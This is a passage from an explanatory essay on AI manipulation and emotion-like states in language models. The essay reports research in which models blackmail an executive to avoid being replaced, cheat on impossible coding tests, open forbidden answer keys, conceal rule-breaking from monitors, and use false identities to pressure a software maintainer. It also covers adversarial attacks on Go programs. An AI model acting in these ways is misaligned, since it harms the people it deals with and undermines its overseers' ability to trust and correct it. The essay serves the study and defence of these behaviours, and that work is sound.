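Other features of the laboratory may exaggerate the effects. Paid participants have to keep talking to the chatbot, while an ordinary user can close the window or ask a friend. People also change their minds more easily about a hypothetical purchase than about a real one. The estimates could therefore be too high for an ordinary user making a careful decision and too low for someone who is isolated and relies on the same chatbot every night.

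Simulated users let researchers test more aggressive behaviour without hurting anyone. When Akbulut and colleagues used language models in place of human participants, 64.5 per cent of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one cue, about twice the rate in its conversations with people. They attribute the increase mainly to differences in how simulated and real participants converse. Such tests can show what a chatbot will say, but simulated participants have no savings to lose, so the tests cannot show whether a frightened person would have given in.

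## Whether the machine really feels no pressure, and what follows if it does not

Experiments on persuasion measure changes in people. But the idea that people are at a psychological disadvantage against AI also depends on the claim that the machine feels no pressure.

That claim was true of Deep Blue, which represented danger only as a lower score. When a favoured move starts to look bad, as one did in Game 2 of the 1997 match, a frightened person might rush or fixate on a single threat. Deep Blue kept comparing scores, and nothing in the program made it calculate less accurately when it was losing.

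Language models are harder to judge. They learn from text by and about people who are afraid, angry or desperate, and a model needs some way of representing these people's emotions to predict what they will do next.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then fed the stories back to it and recorded its activations. For each emotion e they calculated

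v_e = (average activation in stories about e) − (average activation across all the emotions).

They also removed patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text. The resulting emotion vector measures how active the concept of an emotion is when the model reads or writes something new. For example, as the painkiller dose in a user's message increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

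Researchers can also steer a model by adding or subtracting such a vector while it runs, as Kirk and colleagues did to vary a chatbot's warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. By the Elo formula, a gain of that size turns an even choice into one where the model picks the activity 77 per cent of the time.

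Steering also affected the model's behaviour in a blackmail test. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table gives the results when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at about 5 per cent of the activations' usual size.

| Steering | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
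|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The researchers used an early, unreleased version of the model, because the finished one readily recognised the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone. Steering also induces the state artificially, so these figures do not show how often a model reaches it by itself. Runs without steering provide weaker evidence. Across six versions of the scenario, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in those that produced more blackmail.

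In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Its rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent under strong steering towards it. Some of the desperate-steered model's reasoning looked composed and methodical, so someone reading it could miss the state affecting the model's behaviour. Steering away from "calm", by contrast, produced outbursts in capital letters.

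### Pressure without steering

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes what looks like panic during ordinary use, in a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. When its team was low on health, the agent repeatedly wrote in its thoughts that it had to heal the team or escape, and its reasoning got noticeably worse. For stretches of the game it stopped using its pathfinding tool. This happened often enough that people watching the game online learned to spot it.

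The report calls this "Agent Panic" and says that the situations caused the model to "simulate" panic. It gives no measurements, and there are other possible explanations. A team is most likely to be low on health in the hardest parts of the game, where any player makes more mistakes. The repeated alarms may also have crowded out other information in the text the model was working from. The report also says that false statements in the agent's notes led it to pursue impossible goals for long periods. Researchers could test whether the repetition was responsible by restarting the game from the same position with the alarms deleted from the text.

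Other models vary widely in how they respond to pressure. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70 per cent of conversations with the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 scored at least 5. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 per cent.

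The difference seems to come from post-training. Before it, the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent. A developer can therefore make a model sound much more or less distressed, and people cannot assume that the next version will react as the last one did.

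Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether rejection also changes what Gemma does. They gave it either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, such as by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 49 per cent of cases after neutral replies and 65 per cent after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key.

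This experiment used no steering, so it is the closest match to a person under pressure who starts to cut corners. But seven rejections are also evidence that the model's honest methods are failing, which would be a reason to look at the answers even for a system without emotion. Measures of frustration and desperation in the activations predicted misbehaviour, even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. However, steering Gemma slightly towards desperation did not increase misbehaviour, though Jhaveri and colleagues consider their steering too weak to rule out a causal role for desperation. Rejection also did not make Gemma worse at a separate arithmetic task.

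The model also recovered quickly by one measure. Its expressed frustration fell almost to zero after one neutral turn, whereas Dong Kim said frustration had affected his poker for a whole day against Libratus. But when the researchers asked the model to rate its own negative feelings, the ratings stayed high.

Emotional pressure from users does not necessarily make a model perform worse. In *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people asked GPT-4o to write a company's public response to complaints about a dangerous toy, then asked it twice to improve the text. Depending on the group, they praised the model, expressed anger at it, told it to feel ashamed or stayed neutral. Raters who did not know which group each text came from scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

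| Tone | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Praise and anger produced significantly more improvement than a neutral tone, while the result for blame could be due to chance. If anger acted on the model as pressure, that pressure did not harm the model's writing. But participants wrote their own messages, and an angry or enthusiastic person may also say more about what to change. The researchers controlled for the length of the messages but not for how useful they were.

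The same participants asked the model whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might lead to 200 job losses. The article's abstract and results section conflict on how anger and blame affected the answers. For example, anger made the model put less weight on the company's interests according to the abstract, but less weight on the public's according to the results. The overall differences between groups also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this part of the study doesn't support a firm conclusion.

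The effect on people was clearer. Bernays and colleagues later had participants email a subordinate who had made a mistake. Those who had blamed the chatbot wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, so berating a machine may do harm even if the machine feels nothing.

### Functional and felt emotion

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sentience, experience that feels good or bad, from functional capacities such as spatial orientation, which a system can have without experiencing anything. By analogy, a state functions like fear if danger triggers it and it leads to caution or escape. It is felt only if being in it is also unpleasant.

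Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that Claude has functional emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. The same emotion vectors activate whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant the model is playing. They also track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad even when reading a cheerful sentence.

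Even the claim that a model has functional emotions is open to dispute. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. By that standard, a model steered towards desperation that calmly writes a cheating program shows only some of the effects that desperation has on a person.

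Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may represent situations, such as having few options left and little time, rather than emotions. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would capture them too. Steering towards "desperate" would then work by making the model continue as if it had run out of options.

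Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model failed to prove something that had no proof, then gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people's satisfaction depends on what they believe they have done, and they are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so the case is compatible with both explanations.

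A better test would use episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed that it had broken a rule. Anthropic analysed these with other tools and found representations of concealment and avoiding suspicion, but did not report whether the emotion vectors were active. If they were inactive during the concealment, a monitor that looked only for desperation would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

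None of this settles whether a model feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an interpretation in which the vectors are evidence of what models have imitated, not of consciousness. It adds that using them as evidence of consciousness requires assuming computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough to be conscious. Philosophers and scientists disagree about that view, and steering experiments cannot test it. For someone bargaining with a model, the functional state matters more than whether the model feels it, because the state can change the model's next move either way.

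### Weaknesses without nerves

A machine that feels no pressure can still have weaknesses, and chess players spent years looking for them. Programs of the 1990s could search only to a limited depth. A program that looked ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, would catch nearly every short trap but could overlook a slow plan that took fifteen. Players therefore built up small advantages in closed positions and avoided exchanging pieces, because programs could search further ahead in simpler positions.

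Hikaru Nakamura used a version of this approach in a fast online game against the program Rybka in 2008. He blocked the position and moved his pieces back and forth. Rybka's evaluation put it ahead, so it opened the position to avoid the draw allowed after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and it lost. Its scoring rule led it to do what an impatient player might have done, although it was not impatient.

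These tactics also hurt the human player. Kasparov later complained that his unusual openings against Deep Blue amounted to "anti-Kasparov chess" as well as anti-computer chess. A player who gives up a familiar style to exploit a machine's weakness may lose more than they gain.

Go programs such as AlphaGo combine neural networks with a search that samples promising lines, so they plan well over the long term but can miss a narrow sequence of exact moves. After falling into such a trap, they may keep playing badly for some time, as AlphaGo did in the game it lost to Lee Sedol. The program's method of choosing moves can explain this without any frustration, even though it looks like tilt.

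In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a much more reliable weakness. They trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. Their program used KataGo's own neural network to predict its replies accurately. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacking program.

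The program's main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong amateur learned to use it without a computer's help. A person who lost this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo does not learn between games unless its developers retrain it.

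Retraining has not fully solved the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

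An ordinary player cannot count on having such a strategy, because it took a specially trained program to find this one. But the result shows that a machine without nerves can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

### Whether manipulation requires a mind

Whether a machine with no feelings or intentions can manipulate people depends on what manipulation requires, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of this.

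Some accounts of manipulation require an intention. Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers appropriate. On this view, a man who tries to make his sister feel guilty, knowing she has done nothing wrong, manipulates her even if she ignores him.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This account suits online platforms, where users rarely see why a message reached them at a particular moment. It fits open guilt trips and nagging less well.

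Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, drops the requirement of secrecy and describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, but does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. A salesman who uses whatever line closes the deal is manipulative on this account, even if the line is true.

Carroll and colleagues include incentives among the features that can make an AI system's behaviour manipulative, along with intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in a certain way if doing so improves its results in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive without deciding whether the system has a mind.

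The table applies these accounts to the delays that IBM's team reportedly programmed, the rook move that a fault caused in Game 1, and a companion chatbot's guilt-inducing farewell.

| What the account looks for | Programmed delay | Faulty rook move | Guilt-inducing farewell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead someone astray | Yes, in IBM's team | No | Yes if someone scripted it; disputed if training produced it |
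| Covert use of a weakness | Yes | No | Partly: the plea is open, but its commercial purpose may be hidden |
| Indifference to the person's reasons | Yes, in IBM's team | No | Yes, if the aim is to keep the user by whatever works |
| Incentive from training | No, because nobody trained the machine to delay | No | Yes, if training rewarded longer conversations |

The delay counts as manipulation on three of the accounts, but the team did the manipulating, through Deep Blue. This may not have been wrong, because competitors accept some deception that customers do not. Chess players are allowed to hide their plans, for example, and poker players are allowed to bluff.

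The faulty move was not manipulative on any account, however much it may have alarmed Kasparov. If the team had kept the fault because it unsettled him, instead of fixing it, the fault would have become a deliberate tactic.

The farewell is the hardest case. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to prolong conversations, and the chatbot learns to say that it will be lonely when users say goodbye. Nobody at the company intended to make users feel guilty, so on an account based on human intention, this is manipulation only if the company discovers the tactic and keeps it. Klenk's account fits better, because the training process kept whatever prolonged conversations, whether or not users had a reason to stay. But his account also requires an aim, and it is debatable whether a training process has one in the relevant sense.

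Looking for incentives avoids that dispute, but a system can have an incentive to manipulate and never do it, for example because other parts of its training prevent it. A chatbot can also make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye even though nothing in its training rewarded this, if the user has written a jealous character for it to play. An incentive is therefore a reason to check a system for manipulation, but it does not prove that manipulation has occurred.

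Someone trying to protect users will find it more useful to look for incentives and indifference to reasons than for a machine's intentions, because a company's records and a chatbot's behaviour can provide evidence of the first two. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame.

### No sympathy, and no spite

Some people think a machine's lack of feeling makes it more dangerous, because nothing will restrain it. A swindler may pity a widow and leave her some of her savings, but a machine that feels nothing cannot pity her. Others think it makes the machine safer, because nothing will drive it to do harm, since it holds no grudges and does not become cruel at the end of a long shift.

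The argument about sympathy leaves out other restraints. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, or can avoid rewarding it for keeping users. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, which does not require sympathy for users. Functional states may also restrain a model. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude away from "nervous", it blackmailed the executive more often and expressed fewer moral doubts.

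Sympathy does not always act as a restraint either. In one test, more of something like affection made a model's advice worse. The user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness to test the belief. When steered towards "loving", it called the user's ability a gift and encouraged them to paint hopeful scenes. Steering it away from "loving" made it more sceptical but harsher.

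The argument about spite is right that a machine without anger will not take revenge out of anger. But a chatbot can learn to make users feel guilty simply because training rewards longer conversations. Anger can also get in the way of manipulation. When the researchers steered Claude strongly towards "angry", it exposed the affair to the whole company and lost the leverage over the executive that a calmer blackmailer would have kept and used.

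If a model has functional emotions, knowing whether they are pleasant or unpleasant is not enough to predict how it will behave. According to Peiris, Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

Because a chatbot does not get tired, it will not snap at a user late at night, but it can make the same appeal to a million people every night, which no human swindler could do.

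Suppose that neither Deep Blue nor a companion chatbot feels anything, including sympathy or spite. The chatbot still poses a much greater risk of manipulation, because Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, while the chatbot talks privately with lonely people and may earn its company more money the longer they stay.

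## How to estimate the risk and reduce it

A chatbot's manipulation risk depends on four factors. Exposure is how many conversations people have with it and who those people are. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative cues, and efficacy is how much it changes people's decisions. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy separately. Severity is how much harm a changed decision does.

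### Why averages mislead

An assessor can divide users into groups and add up the harm to each:

Σ_g N_g × p_g × e_g × s_g.

For each group g, N is the number of conversations, p is the share that contain manipulative cues, e is the share of decisions those cues change, and s is the average harm from a changed decision.

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations a year, 2 million of them with vulnerable users. The figures below are also hypothetical and leave out severity for now.

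| | Vulnerable users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 million | 98 million |
| Share containing cues | 10% | 0.82% |
| Effect of cues on decisions | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Changed decisions | 20,000 | about 16,000 |

The total is about 36,000. Vulnerable users have 2 per cent of the conversations but account for 55 per cent of the changed decisions.

An assessor who had only the averages would underestimate the total by 40 per cent. Across all conversations, cues appear about 1 per cent of the time, and their average effect is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.16 percentage points. Multiplying 100 million by these two averages gives about 22,000.

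The error comes from the average effect of 2.16 points, which gives vulnerable users a weight of 2 per cent, their share of all conversations. Cues can only change decisions in conversations that contain them, and vulnerable users have a fifth of those conversations, so their weight should be 20 per cent. This raises the average effect to 3.6 points and gives the correct total. In general, the average of p × e is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of p and e, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance accounts for the missing 14,000 decisions.

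A chatbot that learns whom to flatter, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, would make this covariance positive, because it uses its tactics mainly on people who respond to them. Safety training could make the covariance negative by leading a chatbot to take more care with people in distress. If cues appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the vulnerable users' conversations and the overall rate stayed the same, the true total would be about 20,000, and the averages would slightly overstate it.

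Differences in severity can widen the gap. If a changed decision costs a vulnerable user £200 and anyone else £20, the total loss is about £4.3 million, while multiplying the averages gives about £0.5 million.

### Finding the numbers

These quantities are all hard to measure. A company can count its conversations, but to count those with vulnerable users, it has to work out who is vulnerable. That is the same information it would need to target them. An outside auditor could count these conversations in a sample and give the company only the totals.

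Published propensity figures can mislead an assessor who ignores what they count. Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 8.8 per cent of replies when the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. If each reply independently had an 8.8 per cent chance of containing a cue, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share would be lower if cues cluster in a few conversations. An ordinary chatbot may have no covert goal, in which case neither figure applies.

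A model's propensity to manipulate in one task may also be a poor predictor of its propensity in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios across six settings, from negotiations to multi-step office work. They ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Any single comparison is unreliable with only six models, but an average this close to zero gives no support for using one propensity score everywhere.

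More capable models might manipulate more. *CogManip* (2026) put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each, and an AI judge scored their use of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models scored clearly higher than the rest, and all four were among the five highest-rated models on Chatbot Arena. The other top-five model, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest rating but was not in the high-scoring group. Chatbot Arena ratings come from users' votes for the reply they prefer, so the pattern could also mean that models trained to please people manipulate more. The scores do not show whether the manipulation would have changed anyone's decision.

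Efficacy is the hardest quantity to measure for the people who matter most. Akbulut and colleagues' results include the effect of good arguments, so we cannot use them directly as e in the formula. The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. The researchers did not test companionship, romance or mental health, where emotional tactics might work best.

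An assessor should therefore report a range. In the invented case, the total falls to about 26,000 if cues change vulnerable users' decisions by 5 percentage points instead of 10, and rises to about 56,000 if the effect is 20 points.

### What companies and official assessments cover

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

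The company classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. That definition fits a government running a propaganda campaign better than it fits manipulation that a model learns in training, because a company that trains a companion chatbot to prolong conversations may not intend any harm.

Smaller harms can also fall below the threshold. The April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk of a model undermining human control, but not manipulation. A chatbot that changed 36,000 decisions a year, most of them costing £20 to £200, could well fall below the threshold and not be covered by a tracked level.

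The rules for repeat testing leave another gap. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first public release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform much better. An update that makes a model more flattering but no more capable might not require a new assessment.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for propaganda, which journalists and opponents can see and answer. Manipulation in private conversations is harder to defend against because nobody else sees it. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside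 accountability.

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, graded from "low" to "critical", alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 reduced the tracked categories to three and left persuasion out. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

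In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejected OpenAI's argument that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm. He pointed out that the old "critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A safety researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that the change was reasonable, because persuasion is vaguer than weapons risks and harder to test before release. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold but a weaker reason to stop tracking the risk, since researchers can at least measure how often a model uses manipulative cues.

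Ten days after the new framework's date, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Keeping the old category might not have prevented this, because the update did not give the model the ability to convince almost anyone of anything.

OpenAI has since begun to cover manipulation again in its documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, the same four risks that the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to assess. The code's definition of harmful manipulation focuses on the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that made many lonely people feel guilty might qualify because of its scale, but the definition seems to have been written with political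 influence in mind.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, reviews evidence and does not set limits for companies. It reports that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. Neither finding gives an assessor a rate to enter in the formula.

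### Agents that choose their own tactics

These assessments mostly concern people talking to a chatbot. AI agents, which can send messages and take other actions to reach a goal, may also pressure people who never chose to use them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that test agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

If nobody told the agents to invent those identities, they chose the tactic themselves. False identities can create social pressure by making a request seem to have more supporters than it does. The maintainer refused, so the tactic failed here, but one case is not enough to estimate how often agents try such tactics or how often people give in.

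The incident also shows that counting a company's users can understate exposure, because its agents may contact many other people. A warning tool in the user's chat window would not protect those people. Requiring agents to identify themselves as AI and preventing them from creating accounts under invented names would help more.

Zaman and colleagues found that what leads models to manipulate depends on the task. Instructions and incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. They found this pattern in five settings and confirmed it in a sixth. A test that varies only the instructions could therefore miss an agent that behaves honestly until its task becomes hard.

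### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers those that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

Both bans apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that once keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half would probably not meet this condition, though the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure smaller effects, partly because minor harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

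The Act does not require proof that a company meant to cause harm. Both provisions can apply when a system has the effect of materially distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective, so the bans can cover learned effects. The word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a) still lets a company argue that nobody intended its chatbot to use manipulative techniques. Article 5(1)(b) omits the word, but the user must have one of the listed vulnerabilities, and it is uncertain whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

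California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and imposes specific duties on operators instead of a general ban on manipulation. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

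Someone injured by a violation can sue without proving that the operator intended to manipulate anyone. But an operator that meets these duties can still train its chatbot to make adults feel guilty about leaving. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that restriction.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. This ban depends on the provider's intention, so it suits effects that are designed. Other provisions applied regardless of intention, including a ban on emotional manipulation, a required reminder to pause after two hours of continuous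 use, and a ban on companion services obstructing users who wanted to leave. If applied as drafted, the ban on obstruction would cover manipulative replies to a goodbye more directly than either the European or the Californian law.

### Warning people during a conversation

Laws mostly work by changing what companies do. Researchers have also tested tools that warn users while a conversation is under way.

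In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate language model detects a manipulative message. They had 150 people in the United States use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user, claiming to have human memories or favouring one product. In one case it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than one nearby.

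The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. They recorded how often participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations and how often they clicked an icon to flag its manipulative messages.

| Protection | Followed the recommendation | Flagged the message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
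| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss had a statistically clear effect on people's choices. It reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, though the groups were small and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received this warning.

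People who were warned resisted manipulation more, but did not report more of it afterwards. In every group, at least half of the participants flagged nothing. People who saw the dog bark may have felt no need to flag the message, but that cannot explain why the unprotected group flagged so little. People flagged claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, yet still followed 73.3 per cent of the recommendations that came with them.

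The warnings may have made people suspicious of good suggestions as well as bad ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for the manipulative recommendations, so their figures cannot rule this out. The dog also gave about four alerts per person at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the requirement made the warning worse.

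In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed warning with 488 people. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot tried to lead them towards a harmful belief without revealing its aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might steer them towards risky decisions. About half also had DISARM, an interface that labelled manipulative replies and could highlight the phrase responsible, name the tactic and explain the chatbot's hidden incentive.

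People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 per cent reduction. With DISARM, they also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their stated willingness to act on its advice fell less. In about 40 per cent of their messages, they continued the conversation without resisting. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent and argued with what it said about six times as often.

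This is strong evidence that a well-informed warning can reduce manipulation, but DISARM read the tactic and incentive from a plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, which a real tool would not have. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the text of 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two of the researchers was only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model's agreement with them was no higher than 0.11.

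AI Watchdog's detector did much better: its labels matched the planned tactics about 80 per cent of the time. Its task was easier, because the researchers had told the chatbot to use five fairly conspicuous tactics, while DISARM's chatbot could choose from 17 and was told to be subtle. A detector that catches obvious flattery may therefore miss the subtle manipulation that users most need to be warned about.

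Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment does not show how the warnings would affect trust in an honest one. It also tested the labels, explanations and summaries together, so learning that the chatbot was steering people toward financial risks may have protected them more than learning the name of its tactic.

Smith and colleagues warn that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", keeping people in a harmful conversation because they think the warnings make it safe. People may also stop paying attention to repeated warnings. A good tool would therefore make it easy to leave the chat and, in serious cases, advise leaving.

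### Matching safeguards to causes

Neither tool removes the cause of the manipulation, and the right remedy depends on what the cause is.

| Kind of effect | Most useful safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental effect | Fix the fault, explain it, and allow rest | People may still see a purpose in accidents |
| Designed effect | Remove the feature, if necessary by law | The company may replace it with a subtler one |
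| Learned effect | Limit training on engagement and approval | Choosing between versions can bring it back |
| Chosen tactic | Restrict the agent's methods, and delay important decisions or get a second opinion | The agent may find a method nobody anticipated |

A delay helps most against false urgency. A bank could hold a large transfer for a day if the customer decided on it during a conversation with a chatbot. The delay gives fear time to fade and lets the customer check whether the deadline was real. It may help less against a belief the customer has already accepted. An AI's effect on opinions tends to fade, but the persuasion experiments do not show that a day is long enough. Delays also slow people down in genuine emergencies and are easier to justify for decisions that are hard to reverse.

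A second opinion can expose a misleading claim when a delay doesn't. It should come from someone who doesn't share the first adviser's incentives, such as a friend or an independent professional. Another chatbot may be a poor choice if its developer also trained it on users' approval, because it may flatter the user in the same way. A rule that two people must approve important software changes would serve the same purpose when an AI agent is pressing a maintainer, because the agent would have to mislead both people.

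Rest periods work best against fatigue, which is usually an incidental effect. Kasparov wanted another day of rest before the last game against Deep Blue, and a match contract can include one. Reminders to take a break may help people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours, but they will not stop attachment from growing through short daily chats. The daily chats in Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted five to ten minutes, so a reminder set for two or three hours would never have appeared.

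Developers can reduce learned effects by limiting engagement-based training. A developer could stop rewarding a companion chatbot for longer sessions or for messages sent after a goodbye. It would also need to apply the same limits when choosing which version to release, and then test for new tactics, like the one Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned after they filtered its training data. Usage and ratings also reveal real faults, so developers who ignored them entirely would lose useful information.

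The invented case shows how much can depend on the developer. If the chatbot used cues as rarely with vulnerable users as with everyone else, it would change about 18,400 fewer decisions a year, roughly half the total. A warning tool that reduced changed decisions by 78 per cent, the amount by which DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs, would prevent about 1,600 of them if vulnerable users had it in a tenth of their conversations. Even if they had it in every conversation, it would prevent only 15,600.
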